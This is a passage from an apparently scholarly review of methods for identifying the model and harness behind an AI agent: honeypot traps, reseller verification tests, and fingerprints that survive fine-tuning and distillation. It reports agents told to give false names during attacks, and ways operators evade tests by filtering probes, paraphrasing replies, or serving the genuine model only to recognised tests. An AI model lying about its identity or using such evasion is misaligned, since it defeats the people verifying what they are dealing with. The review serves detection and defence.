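The ranges cover tests on familiar conditions, on a new kind of attack and on a new harness. The text classifier does much better than guessing, which would be right about 7 per cent of the time, but it adds only two or three percentage points to the combined result. Most of the 90 to 92 per cent comes from agents that named their models truthfully. The text evidence loses at most four percentage points in a new harness, less than the browser evidence did.

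### When the agent lies about its name

Pasquini and colleagues tested what happens when an operator expects such questions. They told six models to conceal their identity and gave them a false name, which the agents used in 92 per cent of runs. On the A2A trap, the accuracy of declarations fell from 95 to 8 per cent. The combined method's accuracy fell just as far, because it accepts any valid declaration. The text classifier's accuracy fell only from 81 to 77 per cent.

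Both text figures are well above the 51 to 54 per cent in the main A2A test. The concealment test used only one kind of attack, gaining initial access, and one harness for each model, and the stored averages already covered that attack and those harnesses. The main test also counted a run as a failure if the agent wrote nothing. This may have happened less often in the concealment test, because an agent trying to gain access has a strong reason to complete the forms. The choice of models probably matters less, since these six averaged 53 per cent on text in the main test under familiar conditions, compared with 49 per cent for all 15. The concealment test is therefore stronger evidence that a false name barely changes the writing than that text identifies four models in five.

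Pasquini and colleagues propose accepting a declared name only if they hold reference text for that model. This raised combined accuracy under concealment from 8 to 79 per cent. But all three false names in the test belonged to models without reference text, so the rule was certain to reject them. An attacker who chose the name of one of the 15 reference models would still get past this rule.

The rule also cannot name a model the defender has never studied, whereas a declaration can. In a small public deployment, a trap recorded an attack by an agent it identified as DeepSeek-V4.1 in DeepSeek Harness, although the researchers had prepared for neither the model nor the harness.

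An earlier honeypot study reports a higher figure without asking for names. According to Pasquini and colleagues, Ediga and Chattopadhyay's *Trace* (2026) identified the model family from an agent's shell commands in 98 per cent of sessions. The study used seven models, one from each family, in a single scenario resembling a hacking competition, and drew its training and test sessions from the same conditions. A defender facing several versions of each model and unfamiliar attacks should expect lower accuracy, though nobody has measured how much lower. *Trace* does not try to identify the harness.

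### Reading the harness separately

Other researchers identify the agent's software rather than its model. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) records how web agents set up encrypted connections, what their page requests contain and how they use the browser. Its three open-source agents all ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so that differences between them would come from their software. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) used 41 features of 33,580 pull requests (proposed code changes) to distinguish five coding-agent products.

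Pasquini and colleagues built a fourth trap that tests the harness directly. The trap imitates a system for updating a company's remote computers, with a log that leaks three credentials. Some harnesses shorten anything that looks like a secret before the model reads it, and their rules differ:

| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Whole | Shortened | Whole | Whole |
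| Two-part signed token | Shortened | Whole | Whole | Whole |
| Three-part signed token | Shortened | Shortened | Whole | Whole |

If the agent tries to log in with a shortened credential, the way the credential was shortened reveals the harness. If the agent submits a two-part token in full, the harness is not Hermes Agent. Every harness leaves at least one credential intact, so the agent can always continue.

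Time limits help distinguish between harnesses that aren't disguised. The trap waits 150 seconds before replying to one request. Some harnesses end the waiting command after a fixed time, while others leave it running and let the model continue with something else. The trap records when the connection closes and whether other requests arrive in the meantime.

The agent also has to check several failed computers, and many models issue the calls for all these checks in one step. The requests overlap if the harness runs the calls in parallel, but if it runs them one at a time, each request arrives only after the previous reply.

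Pasquini and colleagues wrote their rules from the default settings of about twenty harnesses before running the test. Each observation rules out some harnesses, and the method looks for one that fits all the observations. It identified the right harness in 92 per cent of runs: 87 per cent for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, 93 per cent for OpenCode and 96 per cent for Claude Code. In 44 per cent of runs, it had evidence that only the harness could have produced, and it was right every time. For most of its other correct answers, it used weaker evidence that the model could also have produced, for instance by setting its own time limit. One mistake occurred because the model in OpenCode requested its checks one at a time, so they could not have overlapped. Three of the other failures were caused by short sessions of four to six requests.

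The researchers acknowledge a confound in the Claude Code result. They ran only Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and did not run it in any other harness, so a habit of the model could be mistaken for a property of the software. This matters most for the 59 per cent of Claude Code runs that the method identified from the weaker evidence. Testing several models in Claude Code, and Opus 5 in other harnesses, would separate the two.

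Recognising the harness could also help to identify the model. The browser classifiers failed on a harness absent from their training data but worked once it was added. An observer who identified the harness first could then compare the agent with reference data collected in that harness. None of these studies has tested the two steps together on an agent whose model and harness were both unknown.

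## Can a claim to be a particular model be checked from outside?

If the supplier says its agent runs on Claude Opus 5.5, the laboratory only has to check whether the agent's answers are consistent with that model's, so it needs reference answers from just one model.

The supplier may itself have been misled about which model its agent runs on. Many operators buy access to models from a reseller, which passes their requests to a model and returns the answers. A reseller that charges for an expensive model and runs a cheaper one keeps the difference. Most research on verification therefore assumes the tester is a reseller's customer, who can send the same question hundreds of times. The laboratory could test its own provider this way, and the supplier could test the service behind its agent, but the laboratory could not realistically ask the supplier's sales agent the same question 250 times.

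### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated verification as a two-sample test, a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The customer collects one set of answers from a trusted copy of the named model and another from the suspect service, with the same prompts and settings. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the trusted copy gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) the same probability for the service. The null hypothesis is that the two are equal:

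$$H_0:\; P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every answer } y \text{ and every prompt } x \text{ in the test}$$

The test raises a false alarm if it rejects this hypothesis when the service is honest, and it misses a substitution if it fails to reject the hypothesis when the service is not. The customer sets the false-alarm rate in advance, usually at 5 per cent. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference.

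Comparing answers one by one does not work, because even a service running the model it claims to run rarely produces exactly the same text as a reference copy. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) turned off random sampling and sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of the same models. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in processors and software.

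Gao and colleagues instead measure how similar the answers are on average, using a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If *y* and *y′* are answers from the trusted copy, *z* and *z′* are answers from the service, and *k* measures the similarity of two answers, then

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the last is twice the average similarity between the sets. The function *k* counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token.

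Suppose a prompt calls for a one-word answer. The trusted copy answers "red" 70 per cent of the time and "blue" 30 per cent, while the service gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the trusted copy agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two answers from the service agree with probability 0.5, and an answer from the trusted copy agrees with one from the service with probability 0.5. The distance is the sum of the first two probabilities minus twice the third, or 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. If the service also answered "red" 70 per cent of the time, the distance would be zero.

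Chance alone produces some distance between two finite sets of answers. To find out how much, the customer can pool the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance. After a thousand shuffles, the test rejects the null hypothesis if the original distance is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 per cent against models with compressed weights or a watermark, which is a hidden statistical mark in the text. It was better at detecting when one model had been substituted for another, and caught every swap among 13 models except some within the Llama family, where its power was about 75 per cent.

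More recent tests use multiple-choice questions, which need much shorter answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks five questions 50 times each and compares how often each option comes up. For the four models studied most closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, more than 99.5 per cent of the decisions were correct. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus at most 96 cents to collect a reusable set of reference answers. In these tests, the honest service was the same official interface, with the same settings, that had supplied the reference answers, whereas a real reseller would differ in more ways.

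Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. A customer who tests an honest service once a month at the 5 per cent significance level has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

### What a difference can mean

A rejection shows that the service's answers differ from the reference answers, but not why. The provider may have substituted another model. Or it may have stored the right model's weights with less precision, added instructions, changed the sampling settings or made a mistake in its software.

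Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed, including every service from Perplexity. The distance between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and Meta's original was about as large as the distance between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The sample answers suggest that Perplexity may have been running the right model with a setting that makes output less random, rather than a different model. When asked to continue a passage about a film book, Perplexity's version named the same publisher and year all three times, while the original's answers varied.

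A customer may not care whether a model has been compressed, because the loss in accuracy can be small. On a general knowledge benchmark, Cai and colleagues measured 78.2 per cent accuracy for Llama-3-70B and 77.8 per cent for a version with 8-bit weights. Text classifiers could not tell 8-bit versions from the originals, scoring between 48 and 52 per cent where guessing would score 50. Cai and colleagues also found that Gao and colleagues' test detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues had reported good results against 8-bit compression, using similar prompts and answers of the same length, and the disagreement remains unexplained.

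### The resellers behind 187 papers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of resellers. It examines what it calls shadow APIs, services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without disclosing where they get it, often in countries the developers do not serve. Zhang and colleagues searched the published code of research papers and found 17 such services in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

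An audit of three of the services between September and December 2025 covered eight models from each, 24 endpoints in all. LLMmap, which identifies a model from its answers to eight questions, matched 11 endpoints (45.83 per cent) to a model other than the one being sold. Another three matched the right model but were unusually far from its reference.

| Sold as | LLMmap's closest match | Endpoints |
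|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 1 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open model | 1 |

Some of these matches are hard to believe. A reseller would lose money by supplying GPT-5 to customers who had paid for GPT-5-mini, so that match may be an error. The two "GPT-5" endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B scored two to eight percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, while Qwen2.5-7B, a model about the size of GLM-4-9B, solved 3 per cent of the problems. LLMmap reports the closest model on its list, which in both cases was still far from a match. The endpoints may have run a strong model that was not on the list,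 or GPT-5 with unusual settings.

Zhang and colleagues checked their methods on six services of their own, three honest and three that substituted other models. LLMmap raised false alarms in 3 per cent of trials and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test raised false alarms in 4.7 per cent and missed 18.7 per cent. The substitutions copied patterns from LLMmap's earlier results in the audit, so these rates may not hold for other substitutions.

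The most striking loss of quality occurred at three resellers' endpoints that LLMmap correctly identified as Gemini-2.5-flash. On MedQA, a set of questions from the American medical licensing examination, the model scored 83.82 per cent through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through each reseller. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have run the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money. A customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the drop in quality. The same endpoints also gave less harmful answers to one type of attack on the model's safety training, scoring about 0.67 for harmfulness, compared with 0.90 for the official service. A researcher who used them would have underestimated how vulnerable the model was.

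A higher price did not predict a smaller loss of accuracy, though 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest effect.

Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching another model supports the conclusion that the reseller used that model but does not prove it, and does not show that the reseller meant to deceive. If a service passes, it means only that the test found no evidence of substitution. Their results cover 3 of the 17 services, and any of the three could have changed its model the day after testing.

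### Testing the choice of tools

Hidden instructions are a common cause of false alarms. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of tokens sent to 75 endpoints on the routing service OpenRouter with the number the provider reported receiving. The counts for 44 per cent of the endpoints did not fit the model's official message format, and some of these endpoints had added instructions that the customer could not see.

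AgentProv tests which tool a model chooses rather than the text it writes. The auditor asks the model to do something ordinary, such as scheduling a meeting, and offers several tools that would do it equally well. The tools' descriptions are equally long and their order is random, so a consistent preference must come from something else, such as the model's training. The full test runs 20 such situations 50 times each, for a total of 1,000 requests. It then calculates the MMD, scoring the similarity of two choices as 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ, as in the example with red and blue.

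The test, which compares tool choices, distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 small open models and never rejected a model compared with itself. It also distinguished all 36 pairs among nine OpenAI models. Gao and colleagues' test, which compares text, did just as well on the open models, so the advantage of using tool choices is not greater accuracy on those models.

To measure false alarms, Wang, Zhao and colleagues gave five open models a system prompt that was a single space, a short sentence or a paragraph about customer service. The models themselves stayed the same, so every rejection was a false alarm.

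| Test | What it compares | False alarms in 15 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 10 (67%) |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text and the reference model's probabilities | 8 (53%) |
| LLMmap, adapted | Meaning of the text | 3 (20%) |
| AgentProv | Choice of tool | 1 (7%) |

*DiFR* (2025) explains that the rank-based test checks how highly the reference model would have ranked the service's output tokens. The test therefore needs that model's probabilities, which commercial developers rarely provide in full.

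A single space made Gao and colleagues' test reject three of the five models. Fifteen trials are too few to establish a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent, and all five models were very small, but the difference between one mistake and ten is unlikely to be due to chance. Longer instructions could still change a model's choice of tools, especially if they specified which tools to prefer.

The auditor has to supply the list of tools, which a customer of a model service can do but the laboratory could do only in part. The laboratory could offer several equivalent ways to submit a quotation in its ordering system and record which one the supplier's agent chose, but it would get only one choice per visit and would not know the agent's instructions.

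### When only some requests go elsewhere

A dishonest provider can make detection harder by substituting another model for only some requests. Suppose it sends a random share *q* of them to a cheaper model whose answers are unmistakable, meaning that the genuine model would never give them. The probability that all *n* test requests reach the genuine model is

$$(1-q)^n$$

For a 95 per cent chance of catching the substitute at least once, the chance of missing it on every request must be no more than 0.05. With *q* = 5 per cent, that takes at least 59 requests.

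Models' answers usually overlap, so no single answer proves anything. Suppose the genuine model answers "blue" half the time and the substitute 90 per cent of the time. If the provider diverts 5 per cent of requests, the service will answer "blue" 52 per cent of the time, and the customer has to distinguish 52 per cent from 50. In general, the difference is *qd*, where *d* is the difference between the two models' rates, here 0.4. The random error in the measured rate shrinks only with the square root of *n*. For a 5 per cent rate of false alarms and a 5 per cent rate of misses, the customer needs approximately

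$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+1.645)^2\,p(1-p)}{q^2d^2}$$

where *p* is the genuine model's rate, here 0.5, which the customer is assumed to know exactly. The number of requests grows as 1/*q*², so halving the share makes the test four times as expensive.

| Share of requests diverted | Requests needed if answers are unmistakable | Requests needed if answers overlap as above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | about 70 |
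| 20% | 14 | about 420 |
| 5% | 59 | about 6,800 |
| 1% | 299 | about 170,000 |

Better questions reduce these numbers but don't change how fast they grow. The results for AgentProv show roughly the same pattern. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o for half of the requests, the measured distance, after subtracting what chance alone produced, fell to 29 per cent of its value under full substitution. A square law predicts 25 per cent. The test missed this substitution at 50 per cent of requests and caught it at 60. It also missed GPT-5.4-mini replacing GPT-5.4 for 60 per cent of requests. Wang, Zhao and colleagues correctly conclude that a provider must serve the genuine model for a substantial share of requests to escape detection, but a provider that diverts half of its traffic still saves a great deal of money. Cai and colleagues found that when a provider sent 20 per cent of requests to a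 compressed version, Gao and colleagues' test rejected the service hardly more often than it would have rejected an honest one.

A customer who has reference answers from both models can try to estimate the share. Miao and colleagues write the probability of answer *z* from the service as a mixture of the genuine model's probability θ₀ and the substitute's θ<sub>s</sub>:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}}(z) = (1-q)\,\theta_0(z) + q\,\theta_s(z)$$

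They then look for the substitute *s* and the share *q* that make the observed answers most likely. In the example above, if a service answered "blue" 54 per cent of the time, the estimated share would be 10 per cent. With only 250 answers to this one question, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, so the true share could be zero. Using several questions narrows the margin. Miao and colleagues tested the method in simulations that drew answers from their stored references, and the estimates improved with more requests.

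If a provider openly states that it uses a second model when the first is overloaded, the customer can use the same calculation to estimate how often this happens.

This arithmetic assumes that the provider chooses which requests to divert at random, one at a time. If it assigns each customer or conversation to a model, or diverts requests only at busy hours, 59 requests sent in one quiet minute may all reach the same model and amount to little more than one test. The customer should spread its requests over different times and, if possible, different accounts.

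### When the provider recognises the test

A provider that recognises test requests can send those to the genuine model and everything else to the cheaper one. Cai and colleagues describe how it could recognise them by comparing each request with known benchmark questions, word for word or by meaning. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, the share of tests it sends to the cheaper model falls from *q* to *q*(1 − *r*). With *q* = 5 per cent and *r* = 90 per cent, the customer needs 598 unmistakable tests instead of 59. If the provider recognises every test, no number of tests can reveal the substitution.

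Published questions are easy to recognise, and so is a customer who asks for a random number fifty times in a row. Miao and colleagues' way of combining questions gives some protection when the provider recognises only a few of them. Each question *j* produces a *p*-value, the probability that an honest service would differ from the reference by at least as much as this one did. For *J* questions, they calculate

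$$T = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\!\big[\pi(\tfrac12 - p_j)\big]$$

This formula lets one very small *p*-value dominate the result. If four of the five questions give an unremarkable 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined *p*-value is about 0.005, and the test still rejects the service.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private and replacing them often. Their tests are ordinary requests to use a tool, so new ones are easy to write and resemble normal work. Repeating a few of the customer's real requests at irregular intervals would disguise the tests best, but these requests may distinguish the models less well.

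The customer can also ask for the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens, which are far more sensitive to a change of model than text is. But the provider decides whether to return them, and it can supply genuine ones when it recognises a test. Cai and colleagues conclude that no text-based method reliably detects a provider determined to cheat, and they consider special hardware the most promising remedy.

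### The need for a trusted copy

Every test in this section compares the service with a copy of the named model that the customer already trusts. For an open model, a customer with the necessary hardware can download the weights and run them. For a closed model such as Claude Opus 5.5, the customer can check a reseller against the developer's own service.

An outsider cannot check the developer in the same way, because nobody else has an independent copy of the model. If Anthropic changed the model behind the name Opus 5.5, the reference would change too. An outsider can at most save the model's answers and repeat the test later, as Gao and colleagues suggest for detecting changes over time. This shows whether today's model behaves like last month's, but not whether either was the model the developer had described.

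Outsiders cannot check a claim that an agent runs on an unreleased model or a private variant. If the supplier had fine-tuned a model on its old sales letters, only the supplier or its host could provide reference answers. The agent would probably fail a test against the public original even if the supplier had described it honestly, because fine-tuning also changes a model's answers on unrelated subjects. After Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on a thousand examples of computer code, their test could usually detect the change in its continuations of Wikipedia articles.

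## Does identification survive fine-tuning, imitation and disguise?

The supplier may run a model that nobody else has. For example, the supplier could have downloaded an open model such as Qwen, trained it further on old sales letters and compressed it to fit a cheaper computer. The laboratory won't find this modified model on any list of candidates, but it may still be able to learn which released model the supplier started from.

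Methods that identify an exact model often do badly at identifying the model it was fine-tuned from. Gao and colleagues' test, for example, is sensitive to fine-tuning, which makes it useful to a reseller's customer but less useful to anyone trying to recognise a related model.

### What fine-tuning and compression do to a fingerprint

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, built LeaFBench, a benchmark for measuring how well fingerprints survive such changes. It contains 149 models and configurations based on seven open models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. A model counts as derived from another if it inherits a substantial part of the other's weights. Eight methods scored the similarity of 1,937 pairs, made by matching each of 13 source models with all 149.

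The main measure is AUC, called AUROC in the browser study. It is the chance that a related pair of models scores higher than an unrelated pair, so guessing gives 0.5. White-box methods, which read the weights, scored up to 0.995. The best, PDF, compares how the spread of certain weights varies from layer to layer. Black-box methods, which see only replies, scored between 0.581 and 0.712. With a threshold that wrongly matched 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, PDF found 99 per cent of related pairs, while no black-box method found more than 36 per cent.

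The table shows the AUC for each kind of descendant. TRAP, a black-box method, searches for a string that makes the source model give a chosen answer, then checks whether the suspect gives the same answer.

| How the descendant was made | PDF (reads weights) | LLMmap | Gao and colleagues' test | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to follow instructions | 1.000 | 0.682 | 0.725 | 0.757 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.981 | 0.535 | 0.505 | 0.619 |
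| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 1.000 | 0.566 | 0.509 | 0.661 |
| Compression to less precise weights | 1.000 | 0.551 | 0.589 | 0.743 |
| Merging with another model's weights | 1.000 | 0.579 | 0.568 | 0.670 |
| Distillation | 1.000 | 0.515 | 0.561 | 0.567 |

After full fine-tuning, LLMmap and the test by Gao and colleagues did little better than guessing. The low scores for compressed models are harder to explain, since Cai and colleagues found that text classifiers could not tell 8-bit models from the originals. The scores may be low partly because the benchmark also compares compressed chat models with sources that have had no chat training, and black-box methods generally did worse with such sources. LLMmap, for example, scored 0.535 when the source was the pre-trained Qwen2.5-14B and 0.768 when it was the chat version.

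The laboratory can't use PDF on the supplier's model unless the supplier hands over the weights. Without them, the laboratory has to look for signs of an ancestor model in the replies.

### Looking for an ancestor in the replies

ZeroPrint, which Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reading Between the Lines*, measures how a model's output changes when its input changes slightly. It starts with two pieces of unfinished computer code and makes four variants of each by swapping words for similar ones. It sends all ten prompts to the model 20 times and converts the prompts and the replies into embeddings, averaging those of the replies to each prompt. If Δ*x* is the difference between a variant and its original, and Δ*y* the difference between the corresponding replies, ZeroPrint estimates the matrix *J* in

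$$\Delta y \approx J\,\Delta x$$

This matrix is the fingerprint, and two models count as related if their matrices correlate strongly enough.

The argument for the method is that a model's sensitivity to its input carries more information about its weights than its output does. Shao and colleagues prove this only for a single artificial neuron, under an approximation, while a language model has a vast number of neurons. The estimate of this sensitivity is also very rough, because the method uses only four differences per prompt to determine a matrix of 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000.

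On LeaFBench, ZeroPrint had an AUC of 0.720 and TRAP had 0.712, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Using 14 variants per prompt raised ZeroPrint's AUC to 0.778 but required 600 requests instead of 200.

*STEMMA* instead looks for inherited mistakes. Its name comes from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars infer which text was copied from which by the variants they share. The method starts with 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions and keeps 40 that meet these conditions:

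- The source model gives the same answer when the options change places.
- It clearly prefers that answer to the next best one.
- The answer is wrong, and an unrelated model rarely gives it.

The suspect model then answers each question with the options in four different orders. Its score is the share of the 160 answers that match the source's.

In one example, the chat version of Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with its pre-trained source on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B agreed on 10. With 40 randomly chosen questions, the figures were 32 and 21, so most of the contrast comes from how the questions were selected.

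*STEMMA* reports an AUC of 0.967 on 770 pairs from 56 public models. Its method identified 87.8 per cent of related pairs while wrongly matching 1 per cent of unrelated ones. On the same pairs, LLMmap had an AUC of 0.665 and ZeroPrint 0.617.

Much of that lead depends on how the researchers formatted the prompts. They fingerprinted pre-trained sources using plain text but gave chat models most prompts in a chat format, and the older methods performed poorly when the formats differed. When every model received plain text, the earlier Model Provenance Testing had a higher AUC than *STEMMA*, 0.988 against 0.965. *STEMMA* still found more related pairs at the 1 per cent error rate, 89.8 per cent against 81.6. The format may also explain part of LeaFBench's poor results for pre-trained sources, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the greater randomness of those models' output.

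Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RAFP*, use prompts that nobody would write by accident. Starting from a string of improbable tokens, they record the model's reply and then adjust the string until the model gives that reply reliably. Fine-tuning mostly involves ordinary language, so it should leave the model's response to such strings almost unchanged. They support this with a bound on the change Δ in the log-probability of the recorded reply after one training update:

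$$\Delta \le \eta L^2\left(\rho + (1-\rho)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}\right) + O(\eta^2)$$

Here η is the size of the update, *L* is a limit on how strongly any one example can affect the weights, ρ is the share of training examples as improbable as the fingerprint, and *n* is the number of examples. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ and is small when ρ is small and *n* is large. But it covers only one update, while fine-tuning takes many, and its derivation assumes that the effects of ordinary examples on the fingerprint nearly cancel out. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

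In those experiments, Tsai and colleagues fine-tuned four models themselves, and between 93 and 100 per cent of the fingerprints survived. In nine public descendants of Llama 2 7B, an average of 60 per cent survived, ranging from 20 per cent for the medical model Meditron to 100 per cent for a Japanese model and one other. Five unrelated models reproduced none of the fingerprints, so even two matches out of ten are some evidence of descent. However, five models are too few to show how often accidental matches happen.

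ZeroPrint, *STEMMA* and RAFP test for a shared ancestor and do not identify the exact model. If an unknown model matches Qwen, it could be Qwen itself, the supplier's version of Qwen or someone else's version. LLMmap and Li and colleagues' AdaptPrint are designed to identify the exact model, but only from among the models available for comparison.

*STEMMA* and RAFP also need more than conversation with the source model, because *STEMMA* uses the probabilities the source assigns to each answer option and RAFP uses its weights to search for prompts. The laboratory could run either test for descent from Qwen, which it can download, but only Anthropic could prepare one for Claude. The laboratory would still have to get a sales agent to answer 160 exam questions or respond to gibberish.

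False ancestry claims can also do harm. If the laboratory compared the supplier's model with 14 unrelated sources, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match would be about 13 per cent. *STEMMA* warns against accusing anyone on the basis of its scores alone, and recommends considering them alongside licences and development records.

### When one model imitates another

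Distillation can give a model the habits of another model from which it inherited no weights. The developer collects a teacher's answers *y* to many prompts *x* and trains the student to make those answers probable. If *T* and *S* are the probabilities that teacher and student assign to an answer, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim T(\cdot\mid x)}\big[-\log S(y\mid x)\big]$$

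This average is lowest when *S*(*y* | *x*) equals *T*(*y* | *x*) for every answer. The formula does not separate useful content from incidental habits, so training also pushes the student to copy the teacher's frequent phrases, its layout and, if it appears in the answers, its name.

If the supplier trains Qwen on answers from Claude, a test of ancestry should point to Qwen, because the weights came from there. A classifier of writing style might identify the agent as Claude, and the agent might call itself Claude. These results would not conflict, because the weights and the style have different origins. But a laboratory that used only the style test could wrongly conclude that Anthropic's model was answering, with Anthropic's safety training and classifiers in place.

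LeaFBench counts distilled models as descendants of the model whose weights they inherited, so its results don't show whether a student can be traced to its teacher. This labelling is also why PDF scores 1.000 on them. The models' replies give black-box methods very little information about this ancestry, and LLMmap's AUC is 0.515, barely above chance. Tsai and colleagues also acknowledge that distillation can weaken or erase their fingerprints.

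Evidence that one model learned from another comes mainly from resemblance, as when Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 resemble Claude. Training on Claude's output would explain the resemblance, but so would training on data from a third party that also supplied Claude's training data, or on the output of another model that had learned from Claude. Resemblance alone can't show which of these happened, or which of two similar models learned from the other.

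A watermark in the teacher's output gives stronger evidence. According to Tsai and colleagues, Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on watermarked text leaves traces in the student, which they called "radioactive". Such a trace would show that the student had learned from watermarked text, but not whether its developer had requested that text from the teacher or gathered it from the web.

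### When the operator tries to hide the model

Fine-tuning and distillation can obscure a model's origin even when nobody intends it. An operator may also filter incoming questions, rewrite the agent's replies or give it misleading instructions.

Filters are most effective against unusual questions. Li and colleagues' relevance filter, which rejected nearly all of LLMmap's questions, also rejected 62 per cent of ZeroPrint's and 89 per cent of those from Gao and colleagues' test. It rejected only 3 of AdaptPrint's 54 questions, which were tailored to each service. Such a filter has to let customers' ordinary questions through, so it barely disrupts the service but also does little to stop a tester who asks about the service's products.

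RAFP's improbable strings are much easier to spot. Tsai and colleagues blocked every fingerprint with a filter set to accept 95 per cent of natural prompts. Such a filter would also turn away about one ordinary customer message in twenty, a real loss for a sales agent. But blocking the fingerprints doesn't have to involve that loss. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) blocked all the fingerprints of RoFL, an earlier version of RAFP, on a small Llama model with no loss of usefulness.

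Tsai and colleagues responded by searching for strings that look more natural. The filter then rejected only 20 per cent of them, but the share that worked fell to 90 per cent on the original model and 80 per cent on a fine-tuned one. Making the strings look even more natural reduced the share that worked on the fine-tuned model to 60 per cent.

The evidence on rewriting is mixed. LeaFBench includes tests in which a small model rephrases the questions or random noise disturbs the choice of words. LLMmap's AUC in these tests was 0.670, close to its 0.682 for ordinary chat models, but that score was already low and had little room to fall. ZeroPrint reports that under similar disturbances its fingerprints kept a correlation of 0.865 to 0.913 with the originals. It does not give the correlation between unrelated models in the same test, and without that comparison the figures cannot show how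 accurate the method is.

Rewriting the replies does more damage, as it did to Fu and colleagues' classifier. Shao and colleagues report that Kurian and colleagues also hid a model effectively by having a second model paraphrase its replies. The operator then has to run two models for every message, and the second may change a price or a delivery date. Shao and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no existing attack combined high effectiveness with low delay.

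Pasquini and colleagues' test with false names showed that instructions change what an agent claims more than how it writes. *STEMMA* also performed well when researchers varied the system prompt, assigned the model a role, gave it retrieved documents or changed how randomly it chose words. Its AUC across 91 such configurations and source models was 0.995. However, none of these configurations was designed to defeat the test, and *STEMMA* does not cover operators who recognise its questions and change the answers. Private questions, or a mixture from several collections, would probably make such evasion harder, according to *STEMMA*.

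### The limit that no test can pass

*Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) treats a model as a probability distribution over replies to each prompt. This makes it possible to calculate the best result any test could achieve.

Suppose the laboratory knows that the supplier uses one of two models and thinks them equally likely. They give reply *y* to a certain question with probabilities *P*(*y*) and *Q*(*y*). The best strategy is to name whichever model was more likely to give the reply that arrived. The probability of being right is

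$$\frac12\sum_y \max\big(P(y),Q(y)\big) = \frac{1+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{2}$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the two models' replies. If one model answers "blue" 60 per cent of the time and "red" otherwise, and the other does the reverse, the distance is 0.2. The laboratory can then be right at most 60 per cent of the time from one answer. A majority of 25 independent answers would be right about 85 per cent of the time.

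If the distance is zero for every input the laboratory can try, its accuracy stays at 50 per cent however many questions it asks. Choosing each question based on earlier replies doesn't help, because those replies give no information about which of the two models is answering.

"Reply" here has to include everything the laboratory can observe, such as timing and tool calls, because two systems that write identical text can still be distinguished if they pause differently. If two files of weights differ but compute exactly the same outputs, only someone who can read the files could tell them apart.

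The same mathematics limits how well a supplier can disguise a model as a weaker one without lowering its success rate. For any result that the laboratory can check, such as whether a calculation is correct, the difference between two systems' success rates can't exceed the total variation distance. Suppose a supplier wants a model that solves 80 per cent of such problems to pass for one that solves 60 per cent. If it keeps solving 80 per cent, the distance is at least 0.2, and the laboratory can identify it from one checked answer with at least 60 per cent accuracy. A perfect disguise would require the stronger model to fail as often as the weaker one, whereas imitating an equally capable model wouldn't require it to solve fewer problems.

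Rewriting can't add information about which model produced the original text. If the supplier passes every reply through the same rewriting step, whichever model wrote it, the distance between two models' replies can only shrink or stay the same. It reaches zero if the agent sends every customer the same message, but such an agent could not negotiate.

### Marks that the developer plants

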